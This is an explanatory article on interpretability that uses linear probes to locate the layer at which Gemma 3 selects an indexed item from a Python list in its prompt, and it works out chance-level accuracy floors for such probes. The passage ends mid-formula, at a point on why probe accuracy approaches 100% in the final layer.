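# Linear probes for which item a transformer retrieves from a list in its context

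## What does it mean for a transformer to single out an item from a list?

Suppose a language model receives two lines of Python, `nums = [2,8,1,9,7,4]` and then `nums[4]`, and has to predict what comes next. The right continuation is 7, because Python counts from zero and index 4 means the fifth item. Even fairly small models get most prompts of this kind right, so somewhere between input and output the model distinguishes the 7 from the other five digits. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks, want to know where this happens. One of their tools is the linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes the prompt. By training one probe per layer, they can find the depth at which the requested item becomes easier to read from the activations than the other items.

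The list in the example is an in-context list, meaning the prompt supplies it. There are a million possible lists of six digits, with six positions to ask about in each. This exact question is unlikely to have appeared in the training data, so the model has to work out the answer from the prompt.

### How list items reach the end of the prompt

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that processes text as a sequence of tokens, short pieces of text from a fixed vocabulary. The tokenizer of Google's Gemma 3 models gives every digit, comma and bracket its own token, so each list item in this sort of experiment sits at one known position. Written as a Python console session, with a start marker, `>>>` before each line and a closing line break, the example comes to 24 tokens. The 7 is the fourteenth token, and the closing line break is at the last position,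 where the model predicts what comes next.

At every token position the network keeps a vector, a long row of numbers, and passes it up through a stack of layers (GPT-3 has 96). This vector is the residual stream. Each layer reads it and adds a result to it, so at any depth the stream equals the token's original vector plus everything that earlier layers have added, as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, explain. What one layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer actively cancels it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the step from one layer to the next as

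h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h_ℓ is the stream after layer ℓ and h′_ℓ is the stream halfway through that layer, after the attention step. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention is the only component that carries information from one position to another.

Elhage and colleagues illustrate this with a transformer that has no layers, which can predict the next token only from the present one. Every prompt ends with a line break, so before the first attention step the vector at the last position is the same for any list and any index. Any information it later contains about the 7 or the 8 has come through attention, either directly from the list or through tokens in between.

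An attention step consists of several heads working in parallel. A head at position t computes a vector there and compares it with a vector from each position within its reach. It turns the match scores into weights that add up to one, mixes information from those positions in proportion to the weights, and adds the mix to the stream at t. *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads* (Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) gives a formula for this in which the sum runs only over positions up to and including t, so a head cannot use information from later positions. Since the token 7 comes before `nums[4]`, its vector is the same whether the prompt goes on to ask for index 4 or index 1, and no layer can mark the 7 as the wanted item at its own position. The model has to make the choice at the 4 inside the square brackets or later.

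Elhage and colleagues also point out that where a head reads from is separable from what it copies, and the vocabulary of list retrieval follows the same line. The 7 is the target, the item that the prompt asks for; the five other digits are distractors. The query is the part of the prompt that specifies the item, here the 4 in `nums[4]`. An item's value is its content, the digit 7. A pointer is an internal representation of which item to fetch, as opposed to what that item is: something that amounts to "the fifth one" and could be the same for any list. (Machine-learning texts also speak of a "query" and a "value" inside every attention head. Those are vectors, and a different matter.)

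*Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way a pointer could lead to a value. The model makes two copies of a reference, an address beside the stored content and a pointer at the later token that needs it. Attention matches the pointer to the address and brings the content to that token. The evidence comes from short stories in which characters fill cups and bottles, so applying this account to `nums[4]` is an analogy, though a natural one. If it holds, "the transformer has singled out the 7" is ambiguous. It can mean that the last position holds a pointer to the fifth item, that the 7 itself has arrived there, or that the 7 has arrived and the distractors are now only weakly represented. The architecture doesn't require these events to happen in the same layer.

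### Retrieval by place and retrieval by content

The query `nums[4]` specifies an item by its position. *The Position Curse* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) calls this position-based retrieval and contrasts it with content-based retrieval, which matches a query to the passage that fits its meaning. For a sequence S of L items, a position-based query can count n places forward from the start, S[n], or backward from the end, S[−n], which is item L−n+1. It can also count from another item at position r, giving S[r+n] or S[r−n]. Different queries can return the same item; in the example list, `nums[-2]` also returns 7.

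A content-based query doesn't depend on the order of the list. Examples include finding the value stored under a key, such as the age filed under "Bob", or finding the one fruit among several objects. Sen Sharma and colleagues studied the fruit case in Llama-70B, an open model with 80 layers. They found a small set of attention heads, mostly in the middle layers, that encode the criterion "is this a fruit?" at the end of the prompt and attend to whichever item meets it. When they transplanted the criterion into a prompt with a different list and a different question, the model ranked the item that met the transplanted criterion above all others in 86% of cases. With the same heads, the success rate was 84% for people's professions but only 4% for words that rhyme, so these heads seem to be used mainly for searches by meaning. Item position also has little effect on them, so they are unlikely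 to be what the model uses to evaluate `nums[4]`.

Retrieval by place seems harder for current models than retrieval by content. Zhang and colleagues gave Qwen3.5-9B lists of 20 letters and had it answer without intermediate reasoning. It named the nth letter from the start 83.9% of the time and the nth letter from the end 16.1% of the time. In their Python test, which had only 20 expressions of each type, the smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 93% on plain forward indexing (the kind used in `nums[4]`), 17% on backward indexing, and 6% on nested expressions such as `xs[xs[k]]`. Their comparison with content-based retrieval is looser because it rests largely on benchmarks such as Needle in a Haystack, in which a model has to find one fact in a very long text. Frontier models now rarely fail such tests, but the tests differ from a list of 20 letters in more than the kind of query.

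The distinction between place and content applies less cleanly to what happens inside the model than to queries, because a model can turn a query by content into a pointer by place. Suppose a prompt states "Alice eats an apple. Bob eats a pear." and asks what Bob eats. The query is a name, so this is retrieval by content. Yet Zhou (2026) found in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations* that the model's state at the end of such a question depends on the order in which the prompt stated the facts, and hardly at all on the name. One of his tests separates the order of facts from the order of names. In "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third name but belongs to the second fact. After questions of this type, the state was closer to the typical state for the fact's place than to the one for the name's place in 99.2% of cases in a Qwen model, and in 96.2% in both a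 Gemma and a Llama model.

### What the output leaves open

An answer of 7 shows that the model retrieved the right item. Barez and colleagues call this kind of evidence behavioural because it comes from pairs of inputs and outputs and treats the model as a black box. It doesn't show at which layer the 7 reached the last position. The model would print the same digit whether that happened a third of the way through the layers or just before the end.

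The output also doesn't show how the model represented its choice. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave a model a prompt in which Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asked what Tim loves. The model could find "tea" by going to the fourth pair, by looking up what belongs with Tim, or by following a pointer to the word "tea" itself. To tell these routes apart, the researchers replaced the model's internal state at the prompt's last token with its state from a rearranged prompt, chosen so that the routes would lead to "jam", "ale" and "pie" respectively. In lists of 20 groups with three linked items each, the route by position dominated at the beginning and end of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of a small Gemma model's answers in the middle.

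The model can also do the fruit search in two ways. Sen Sharma and colleagues found that when the question follows the list, the model mostly searches at the end, using the heads described above. When the question precedes the list, the model relies more on a flag that it attaches to each matching item as it processes the list. The flag is available only in the second case because attention runs backward, so an item's vector can depend on the question only if the question came earlier.

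The output doesn't show what happened to the distractors. The 2, 8, 1, 9 and 4 may never have reached the last position, or later layers may have erased them. They may also still be fully decodable at that position in the final layer, but outweighed by the 7.

### Reading the stream with a linear probe

Researchers have to look at the activations to answer these questions. The method of fitting a separate linear classifier to each layer goes back to *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016), which applied it to image-recognition networks and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points at once.

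For a list of digits it works as follows. The researcher runs a large number of prompts through the model and records the residual stream h at one position and one layer, usually the last position. Each recorded vector gets a label, for instance the digit that the prompt asks for. The probe then computes

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here W is a matrix with ten rows, one for each digit, and b is a list of ten numbers. The expression Wh + b gives ten scores, which softmax turns into probabilities. The digit with the highest probability is the probe's answer. Training adjusts W and b to make the answers match the labels as closely as possible. The model's own weights stay frozen, so training the probe does not change the model. Alain and Bengio note that this training problem is convex, so the fitting cannot get stuck at a solution that is only locally best.

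A linear probe that predicts a digit from a residual stream 2,000 numbers wide has about 20,000 adjustable weights, so with a few hundred prompts it could fit almost any labels, including random ones. Researchers therefore judge it by held-out accuracy, the share of correct answers on prompts not used in training. The held-out accuracy for a given label at a given layer is that label's linear recoverability. Training and testing a probe at every layer shows how accuracy changes with depth. Researchers choose the label, so they can plot one curve for the target's digit and one for the digit at each fixed place in the list. An experiment with Gemma 3 has made this comparison for Python lists.

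Linear probes are deliberately restricted to a linear formula so that they measure how easily information can be read, which is different from whether it is present. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion and the same file shown as hexadecimal code. The code contains everything in the picture, but nobody could quickly spot the lion in it. In an image network, no layer can add information about the input, yet probes still improve with depth. In ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, their error fell from 99% at the input to 31% at the last block. In a transformer, attention can bring new information to the last position at every layer. If probe accuracy for a digit rises there, the digit may have just arrived, or it may have arrived earlier and become easier to read.

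If the model answers correctly, a linear probe on the final vector at the last position should be able to do so too, because the model computes its own prediction by applying a linear map to that vector. Probe accuracy at earlier layers is therefore more informative. Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) argue in *Why Linear Interpretability Works* that linear probes should do well there too, because attention heads also copy information through linear maps, and whatever passes through a linear map has to lie along directions that stay the same from one context to the next. Their theorem assumes that the model reads the information linearly, so it cannot guarantee that every intermediate result takes this form. High accuracy shows that the digit can be decoded, but the model may still not use it.

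A linear probe can score low even when the hidden states contain the answer, because the answer may be in a form that the probe can't decode. For example, Saurez and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97 and replaced its usual linear output with a small nonlinear network. The model reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe on the same hidden states reached about 20%.

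## How is the probe test run, and what did it show for Python list indexing?

The Gemma 3 experiment comes from an individual's blog post from May 2026. The author wanted to find the layer at which the answer to a prompt like `nums[4]` appears, and used gemma-3-4b-pt, a model of about four billion parameters from a family Google released in March 2025. The "pt" stands for pretrained, meaning the model continues text and has not been further trained as a chat assistant. This is the only direct probing study of list indexing so far. It covers one model and one prompt format, it was not peer reviewed, and nobody appears to have published a replication. However, the design is simple enough to copy, and the main effect is large.

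### The prompts and the model's own answers

The test uses 600 generated prompts, each with a list of six random digits on one line and a request for one of them on the next. Each of the six positions is requested in exactly 100 prompts. In one prompt, `nums = [4,3,3,7,0,0]` is followed by `nums[2]`, so the right answer is 3. Digits can repeat, as they do here, so a model that retrieved from the wrong position would still print the right digit about one time in ten.

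All the prompts have the same 24-token layout, and only the six digits and the index change, which is seven tokens in total. Any difference between two prompts' vectors at the last position must come from those seven tokens, which makes the data unusually clean for probing.

Probing for a selected item makes sense only if the model can do the task. Without worked examples, Gemma predicted the right digit on 194 of 200 test prompts (97%). Zhang and colleagues put three solved examples before each question in their tests with letters, partly to show whether counting starts at zero or one. In the Gemma prompts, only the Python notation indicates where counting starts. The table below gives the results by position, with 95% confidence intervals (calculated here by Wilson's method) in the last column.

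| Index asked for | Correct answers | Accuracy | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 31 of 31 | 100% | 89–100% |
| 1 | 39 of 39 | 100% | 91–100% |
| 2 | 32 of 32 | 100% | 89–100% |
| 3 | 30 of 32 | 93.8% | 80–98% |
| 4 | 39 of 40 | 97.5% | 87–100% |
| 5 | 23 of 26 | 88.5% | 71–96% |

There are too few prompts to establish the author's remark that accuracy decreases slightly at the later places. Only 26 prompts asked for the last item, and 23 correct answers out of 26 are compatible with a true rate from about 71% to 96%, which overlaps with the range for the first item. If the model were equally accurate at both places, all three errors would still fall on the last one about 9% of the time.

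All six errors fell in the second half of the list, which hints at a decline in accuracy. If place made no difference, this would happen in little more than 1% of such tests. But the pattern was noticed only after seeing the results, so it deserves less weight than that percentage suggests. Testing the model on all 600 prompts would give 100 answers per place and roughly halve the interval for the last place.

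### Per-index probes and target probes

The author recorded the residual stream at the last position of every prompt, at each layer, and trained two kinds of probe on these vectors.

A per-index probe is trained to output the digit at one fixed position in the list, regardless of which index is in the prompt. With six positions and, by the author's count, 35 layers, there are 210 of these probes. A target probe, of which there is one per layer, is trained to output the digit at the index given in the prompt. For `nums = [2,8,1,9,7,4]` followed by `nums[4]`, the correct outputs at each layer are 2, 8, 1, 9, 7 and 4 for the six per-index probes and 7 for the target probe. If `nums[4]` is changed to `nums[1]`, only the target probe's correct output changes, to 8.

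The per-index probes are there for comparison. If the target probe and the probes for each of the six digits all reached 90% at the same layer, the model might simply be carrying the whole list.

It may seem odd that one vector could hold six digits in a form that a linear probe can separate. The author's hypothesis is that the model has a separate direction for each combination of place and digit, one for "index 0 is 4", another for "index 1 is 4", and so on. Ten digits and six places make 60 directions, and Gemma's residual stream is 2,560 numbers wide. One can write the idea as

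h ≈ c + v(0, x₀) + v(1, x₁) + … + v(5, x₅)

where xᵢ is the digit at index i, v(i, xᵢ) is the direction for that digit at that place, and c is whatever all prompts share. As long as no direction is a combination of the others, a linear probe can pick out the term for one place and ignore the other five.

There is some evidence that networks learn codes like this. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) describes them as tensor product representations, which combine a "filler" (here the digit) with a "role" (its place) and add up the results. The researchers studied small recurrent networks, which process a sequence item by item and end with a single vector, and trained one probe on that vector for each of six places. For the sequence 2 1 7 5 10 5, the second probe has to output 1. Accuracy was near-perfect for plain recurrent networks and lower at some places for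 two more elaborate designs, GRUs and LSTMs. The researchers could also construct probes from the filler-and-role description. It is unclear whether Gemma also holds all six digits at its last position. A recurrent encoder has to pack what it keeps into its final vector, but Gemma's last position can look back at the list at every layer, so it has no obvious need to hold them all.

### Fitting the probes

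The author fitted the probes with scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, a standard routine for the softmax classifier described above. By default, it penalises large weights with C = 1.0 (a smaller C means a stronger penalty) and stops after at most 100 steps. The author doesn't say in the post whether they kept these defaults or how many of the 600 prompts they used only for testing. Anyone repeating the experiment would have to look for both in the linked notebook.

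The accuracies likely come from held-out prompts. A probe of this size would probably score close to 100% everywhere on its training data, but many of the reported accuracies are between 35% and 60%.

If the author held out a fifth of the prompts for testing, each accuracy is based on 120 answers, and an accuracy of 50% has a margin of error of about nine points either way. A five-point difference between neighbouring layers would then mean very little.

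The penalty can also distort comparisons between layers. A probe can use smaller weights on a longer vector, so the same C restrains it less at layers where the vectors are longer. Accuracy could then change with depth even if the digits were equally well separated at each layer. Researchers can avoid most of this by standardising the inputs, which means rescaling each number in the vector to the same average and spread.

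*Shifting Mechanisms* (2026), which compares methods for giving transformers information about word order, documents its procedure more fully. Its prompts list 20 objects, each in a box with a letter, and the probes read the vector at the letter midway through 30-layer models. One probe predicts where in the list a statement stands (20 possibilities, so 5% by chance), and another predicts the object (82 possibilities, about 1.2%). The researchers shuffled the objects between prompts so that an object did not predict its place in the list. They standardised the inputs, set C to 1, trained on 1,000 prompts and tested on 1,000 others. Each prompt supplied 20 examples, so each probe trained on 20,000, compared with at most 600 in the Gemma study. They repeated the procedure eight times with new prompts and reported the spread of the results. The Gemma author reports a single accuracy for each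 probe and layer, with no error bars.

### Thirty-four layers, thirty-five sets of probes

The author counts 35 layers, but the model has 34, which the documentation for Google's Gemma software lists one by one. The author's count probably includes the embeddings, the vectors that the model assigns to the tokens before the first layer. According to the *Gemma 3* documentation for Hugging Face's common software library, a request for the model's hidden states returns one set for the embeddings and one for each layer, for a total of 35.

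Including the embeddings is normal practice. *World Properties without World Models* (2026), a study that probes two language models for facts about places and historical figures, labels them layer 0. The researchers note that most names consist of several tokens, so at layer 0 the last token's vector represents only the final piece of the name, and attention has to combine it with the other pieces in later layers. In the Gemma prompts, the last token is always the same line break, so its embedding contains no information about the list. Each layer 0 probe therefore gives the same answer for every prompt and should score about 10%.

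This doesn't fit the author's description of the results, in which accuracy for the first item never falls below 70% and all six items are present throughout. If one of the 35 points is the embedding, that description cannot be true of it. Perhaps the description covers only the points after the first layer, or the count of 35 has another origin. If a probe did reach 70% on the embeddings, there would be a mistake in the data or the code. Probing the embeddings is an easy check for any experiment of this kind, since the right result is known in advance.

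The count also affects what "layer 13" means. It is the output of the thirteenth layer if the embedding is number 0, or of the fourteenth if the first layer after the embedding is number 0. Either way, it is about 40% of the way through the model. Most of Gemma's layers can attend only to the nearest 1,024 tokens, but the prompt is 24 tokens long, so every layer can attend to the entire list. The attention limit therefore can't explain why anything should happen at that depth.

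### What the accuracies showed

The author plots accuracy against depth for all seven families of probe and describes the curves as follows.

| Digit that the probe predicts | Accuracy across the layers |
|---|---|
| Index 0 | never below 70% |
| Index 1 | high at first, falling between layers 13 and 20; 60% at layer 16 |
| Indices 2, 3 and 4 | mostly 35–60% |
| Index 5 | high at first, falling between layers 13 and 20 |
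| Target | jumps from 30% to 85% at layer 13, then approaches 100% |

Just before layer 13, probes at the last position read the requested digit less accurately than most of the digits at fixed places, and far less accurately than the first digit in the list. From layer 13 on, they read the requested digit more accurately than any of the others.

The author concludes that the model identifies the correct answer by layer 13, then amplifies it and begins to ignore the other items, which later layers slowly overwrite. The evidence that the model identifies the answer by layer 13 is good, at least at the last position, because a jump of 55 points is far too large to be due to chance in the choice of test prompts. The target probe's final accuracy of nearly 100% is less informative, since this was to be expected with a model that answers 97% of prompts correctly. The more informative result is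 that a linear probe can already read most of the answers with about 20 layers still to go.

The claim about overwriting is weaker. The first item is a distractor in five out of six prompts, yet the accuracy of its probe never drops below 70%, even at layers where the target probe is almost always right. Far too few prompts ask for the first item to explain this. So the model can have the answer available while still carrying at least one item it doesn't need. The author suggests that the model may treat the first item differently because expressions like `arr[0]` are common in code, but did not test this.

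The items at index 1 and index 5 become harder to read after layer 13. Later layers may be cancelling them, as overwriting would require. Or the digits may remain, but the growing signal from the target makes them harder to pick out for a probe with only a few hundred training examples. Accuracy curves alone don't distinguish these cases. The 10% line in the author's plot also isn't the right comparison for every curve, because a probe can beat it even when the model hasn't selected an item.

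The author mentions two further limits. First, the probes cover only the last position, and the model may do important work at earlier positions, such as the index or the closing bracket, and at lower layers. Second, a digit that a probe can read may be a by-product that the model doesn't use for its answer. The author suggests testing this with activation patching, which swaps activations between two runs of a model, as Gur-Arieh and colleagues did, but the post doesn't include such an experiment.

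## What accuracy would a probe reach if the model had selected nothing?

A probe that guesses blindly among ten digits is right 10% of the time, and the chance line in the Gemma experiment's plot is at that level. This is the correct baseline for testing whether a vector contains a digit at all. But a target probe may exceed 10% even if the model has selected nothing, because the last position may contain several items from the list, and any of them is a better guess than a random digit. Per-index probes have a similar problem deeper in the model, where the answer is a good guess for every item.

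The post doesn't give floors for these situations. Those below are this report's own calculations for prompts like the post's, with six independent random digits and an index that points to each position equally often.

### Why a linear probe can't look up the item itself

Suppose the last position has received the whole list and the index, and the model has done nothing more with them. If each piece of information has its own direction, the vector is

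h = c + v(0, x₀) + v(1, x₁) + … + v(5, x₅) + u(q)

where q is the index in the prompt, u(q) is the direction for that index, and the other terms are as before. Write [A] for a number that is 1 if A is true and 0 if it is false. Whether the target is the digit d is then

[target = d] = [q = 0]·[x₀ = d] + [q = 1]·[x₁ = d] + … + [q = 5]·[x₅ = d]

Every term here multiplies a fact about the query by a fact about the list, but a linear probe can only add. Its score for the digit 8 is a sum of one contribution from each item and one from the queried index, so an 8 at index 1 adds the same amount whether the query is for index 1 or index 4.

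A list of two items that can only be 0 or 1 shows why this isn't enough. Let f be the probe's score for answering 1 rather than 0. For the list [1,0], f has to be positive when the prompt asks for index 0 and negative when it asks for index 1. For [0,1] it has to be the other way round. But f is a sum of a part that depends on the list and a part that depends on the index, so

f([1,0], 0) + f([0,1], 1) = f([1,0], 1) + f([0,1], 0)

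because both sides add up the same four parts. The left side should be positive and the right side negative, so no linear probe can get all four prompts right.

Othello-GPT, a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello, is a real example of this limit. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) compared two ways of labelling the squares of the board. Linear probes for whether a square is black, white or empty stayed near 75% accuracy at every depth after the first, compared with 61.8% for always guessing each square's most likely state. Linear probes for whether a disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent reached 99.6%. A disc's colour depends on the product of its owner and whose turn it is, just as the target depends on the product of the list and the index. The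 model represented the owner linearly but did not carry out the multiplication that would give the colour.

### What a nonlinear probe would do

A probe with a hidden layer can do the multiplication. Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition*, use a standard identity for this: if a and b are each 0 or 1, then ReLU(a + b − 1) equals a·b, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest alone. One such unit for each combination of place and digit makes 60. Adding up the six units for each digit gives

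score(d) = Σᵢ ReLU([q = i] + [xᵢ = d] − 1)

which is 1 for the target's digit and 0 for all others. A nonlinear probe of this modest size would be right every time from the layer at which both the list and the index are readable at the last position, even if the model never combined them. Its curve would rise when the ingredients arrived, and a researcher could easily mistake that for the layer at which the model selects the item.

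For colour in Othello-GPT, the two-layer probes in the comparison by Nanda and colleagues reached 98.7% accuracy, against about 75% for the linear ones. *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which introduced the model and these probes, also tested them on a version with random weights. Their error there was between 25% and 27%, hardly better than that of linear probes. So a nonlinear probe reaches high accuracy only if the vector contains the information needed to work out the answer. In list indexing, though, the probe should fail if the vector contains that information but the model hasn't selected an item.

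The effect can be large. *Information Routing in Atomistic Foundation Models* (2026) reports a controlled test on models of atoms and molecules. The researchers used linear regression to remove information about chemical composition from the models' vectors, then tried to predict average atomic mass, which depends on composition alone. A linear method explained none of the variation in mass, as expected. Gradient-boosted trees, a flexible nonlinear method, explained between 68% and 95% of it from the same vectors, because the regression had left nonlinear traces of composition.

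*Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (2025) tests whether nonlinear probes that predict the result of a sum might be doing the addition themselves. A probe able to add should succeed as soon as it can read the operands, so the researchers probed for the operands at layer 5. Probes could predict the result accurately only in much deeper layers, so they were probably reading something that the model had computed. This is less reassuring for list indexing, because addition involves carrying and is hard to learn from examples, while picking one item out of six takes the 60 units above.

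Nonlinear probes are still useful. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) points out that they can reveal structure that a linear probe misses, and that the difficulty is choosing a restricted family of them. If the probe can approximate any function, a positive result may reflect the probe's power rather than the representation. For determining when the model selected an item, it helps that a linear probe cannot multiply.

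### The floor for the target probe

A linear probe can still exceed 10% accuracy when the model has selected nothing from the list. How far it exceeds 10% depends on which scores it would learn.

As Alain and Bengio noted, the training loss is convex, so averaging the scores of several probes never gives a loss above the average of their losses. The prompts are also symmetric. If one shuffles the six places and changes the index to match, or swaps the names of the digits throughout, the result is an equally likely prompt. Any probe therefore has a large family of shuffled versions that do equally well across all possible prompts, and their average does at least as well as each of them. That average treats all places alike and all digits alike. The index then adds the same amount to every digit's score and drops out of the comparison. What remains is

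score(d) = a · (number of times d occurs in the list) + constant

with a positive. The best a probe can do by the standard of its training loss is to output the commonest digit in the list, with ties broken arbitrarily.

For `nums = [4,3,3,7,0,0]`, the probe's best guess is 3 or 0, and either is right for two of the six possible indices. In general, if the most common digit occurs m times, the probe is right with probability m/6. For m = 1, all six digits differ, which gives 10·9·8·7·6·5 = 151,200 lists. For m = 2, a list can have one pair (453,600 lists), two pairs (226,800) or three pairs (10,800), for a total of 691,200.

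| Copies of the commonest digit | Number of lists | Chance that it is the target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 151,200 | 16.7% |
| 2 | 691,200 | 33.3% |
| 3 | 144,900 | 50.0% |
| 4 | 12,150 | 66.7% |
| 5 | 540 | 83.3% |
| 6 | 10 | 100% |

The average of m over all million lists is 2.02, and dividing by six gives an accuracy of 33.7%. A target probe would reach at least this accuracy if the vector contained the full list in linear form and the model had selected nothing.

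If the vector contains only some of the items, the floor is lower. Suppose the probe can read k of the items perfectly and the others not at all. Its best guess is the most common digit among those k, and the same kind of counting gives these accuracies.

| Items readable at the last position | Floor for the target probe |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0% |
| 1 | 25.0% |
| 2 | 25.0% |
| 3 | 26.5% |
| 4 | 28.9% |
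| 5 | 31.5% |
| 6 | 33.7% |

Most of the gain in accuracy comes from the first item the probe can read. That item is the target in one prompt out of six, and it matches the target by coincidence in a tenth of the rest. Reading a second item adds nothing, because the first is still at least as good a guess as any other.

Gemma's target probe was at 30% just before the jump at layer 13. At that depth the probes for fixed places could read the first item well and the middle ones only partly, so the relevant floor is probably somewhat below 33.7%, which closely fits the result. If the author tested on 120 prompts, the margin on 30% would be about plus or minus eight points, and any value in the lower half of the table from three items on would be compatible with it. The probe could therefore reach 30% without the model having selected anything, so this result doesn't show that the model had started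 to favour the requested item in the early layers, even though it is three times the chance line in the plot. The 85% at layer 13 is far above every floor in the table.

### How firm is 33.7%?

The calculation gives the accuracy of the probe that minimises the training loss, but other linear rules can be more accurate. In the example with two items that are 0 or 1, outputting the most common digit is right for 75% of prompts, since half of the lists contain one of each. But the rule "answer 1 if 2x₀ + 0.7x₁ + 0.7q is greater than 1" is right for seven of the eight possible prompts. Ordinary training doesn't favour a rule that weights the items so unequally, because the loss penalises confident mistakes, but a probe fitted to a few hundred prompts can end up with unequal weights by chance. The penalty on large weights also makes the probe treat the items unequally if the model represents some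 places in the list more strongly than others.

A simulation would account for these details. A researcher can generate artificial vectors from the additive formula, adjust the noise so that each item is about as readable as in the real model, and fit the same classifier to the same number of prompts. The resulting accuracy is the baseline for that experiment.

The assumption that the list and the index occupy separate additive directions is harder to check because the MLP in each layer is nonlinear. Hänni and colleagues prove that a one-layer MLP with random weights already makes the AND of every pair of features readable by a linear map, if the MLP is wide enough and few of its input features are active at once. "The index is 4 and the item at index 4 is a 7" is such an AND. A linear probe placed after the MLP could in principle add up these ANDs and output the target, even if the model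 had not learned to select anything. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns more generally that a successful probe for an AND may be detecting functions that random activations make available.

This may matter little with 600 prompts. The theorem holds for very wide networks, and its proof builds the linear map from the signs of the MLP's weights, whereas a probe has to learn a comparable map from examples.

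A linear probe may also be able to read more from a trained language model than from a random one. *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features*, a LessWrong post, reported that linear probes could read the XOR of unrelated features from a Llama model. XOR is true when exactly one of two features is true, and a linear probe can't form it from the two features alone. One commenter tried something similar on another model and got above 90% for the single features but at most 75% for their XOR. Another pointed out that computing "or" would give 75%, because it agrees with XOR in three of the four combinations. The attempted replication therefore gives no evidence that its model represented XOR, and its 75%, like the target probe's 30%, looks impressive only when compared with the wrong baseline.

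By-products of this kind can only make the target easier to read, so accuracy at or below 33.7% is good evidence that the probe isn't making much use of them. A slow climb to 45% or 50% would be ambiguous, since either partial selection or by-products could cause it. A jump from 30% to 85% within one layer is much harder to explain without some change in how the model handles the requested item.

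### The floor for distractors after selection

Suppose that at some deep layer the last position contains only the answer and has lost everything else about the list. The per-index probes should then fail, but they won't fall to 10%. Take the probe for index 1. In one prompt out of six, the answer is the item at index 1. In the other five, the answer is some other item, which has a one in ten chance of being the same digit. By always outputting the answer, the probe reaches

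1/6 + (5/6)·(1/10) = 25%

The same holds for all six places, so a curve that levels off at 25% could come from a model that has discarded every distractor.

Mixing the two kinds of prompt can also hide a decline. Suppose a probe reads the item at index 1 with 60% accuracy before selection, whichever index the prompt asks for. After selection, its accuracy could rise to 100% on prompts that ask for index 1 and drop to 52% on the others. The overall accuracy would still be 60%, so the curve would be flat even though the item became harder to read when it was a distractor.

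The remedy is to train the probe as before but score it separately on prompts that ask for the item in its place and prompts that ask for a different item. On the first group, the item is the target, and accuracy should approach 100% after selection regardless of what happens to the distractors. On the second, the item is a distractor, and the floor is 10% because the digits are independent and knowing the answer doesn't help predict the distractor. Accuracy reliably above 10% shows that the vector still contains information about the distractor.

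The Gemma dataset is large enough for this. For each place, 100 prompts ask for it and 500 don't. With five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the data serves once as the test set, all 600 prompts get a held-out prediction. If accuracy is around 10%, the margin of error from 500 prompts is less than three percentage points. Training a second set of probes only on prompts that don't ask for the place in question would also help. A probe trained on all prompts learns to rely partly on the answer, because doing so helps in a sixth of them, and this can lower its accuracy for distractors.

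Even without this analysis, the published figures set a limit. If a per-index probe has an overall accuracy A, it can't be right on more than all of the prompts that ask for its place, so its accuracy on the others is at least

(6A − 1)/5

For the first item, whose accuracy never fell below 70%, this gives at least 64% as a distractor. For the middle items, an overall accuracy of 60% implies at least 52% as a distractor, but 35% implies only 22%. With 120 test prompts, an accuracy of 35% has a margin of error of more than eight points, so the low end of its range is close to the 25% floor. The lowest points on the middle items' curves are therefore only weak evidence that any information about those items remains.

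### Lists without repeated digits

Most of these complications come from repetition. About 85% of random six-digit lists contain some digit more than once, which raises the target probe's floor from 1/6 to 1/3. If the researcher uses only lists with six different digits, no digit appears more often than another, so every item is an equally good guess and the floor is 1/6, or 16.7%.

| Situation | Digits may repeat | All digits differ |
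|---|---|---|
| Target probe, whole list readable, nothing selected | 33.7% | 16.7% |
| Target probe, one item readable, nothing selected | 25.0% | 16.7% |
| Per-index probe, only the answer left | 25.0% | 16.7% |

With such lists, the target probe's floor no longer depends on how many items the vector contains, provided it contains at least one. We can therefore judge whether 30% is high or low without estimating how readable each item is, and it would be well above the floor. The per-index floor falls to 16.7% because a distractor can no longer match the answer by coincidence.

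When distractor prompts are scored separately, the accuracy floor depends on which prompts the probe was trained on. If only the answer remains in the activations, a probe trained on all prompts outputs the answer and is always wrong about distractors, so its floor on those prompts is 0%. A probe trained only on prompts where the item is a distractor can learn to avoid the answer and guess among the nine other digits, which gives a floor of 11.1%.

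The restriction still leaves 151,200 lists. It also improves the behavioural test, because a model that retrieves from the wrong place can no longer print the right digit by luck. For lists of n different items, the target floor is 1/n, whatever the vocabulary size. If someone trained a target probe on lists of 20 different objects out of 82, as in the box prompts of *Shifting Mechanisms*, the floor would be 5%, while guessing among all 82 objects would give 1.2%.

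### Why the curve has to end near 100%

At the other end of the model, the probe's accuracy is high for a reason that has nothing to do with where selection happens. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) writes the last step of a transformer as

logits = W_U · Norm(h_L)

where h_L is the residual stream after the final layer, Norm rescales it, and the matrix W_U turns it into one score, or logit, for each token in the vocabulary. According to the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), Gemma uses RMSNorm. This method divides the vector by its root-mean-square size r and multiplies each entry by a fixed weight, g. The score for digit d is therefore

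logit(d) = (1/r) · w_d · (g ∘ h_L)

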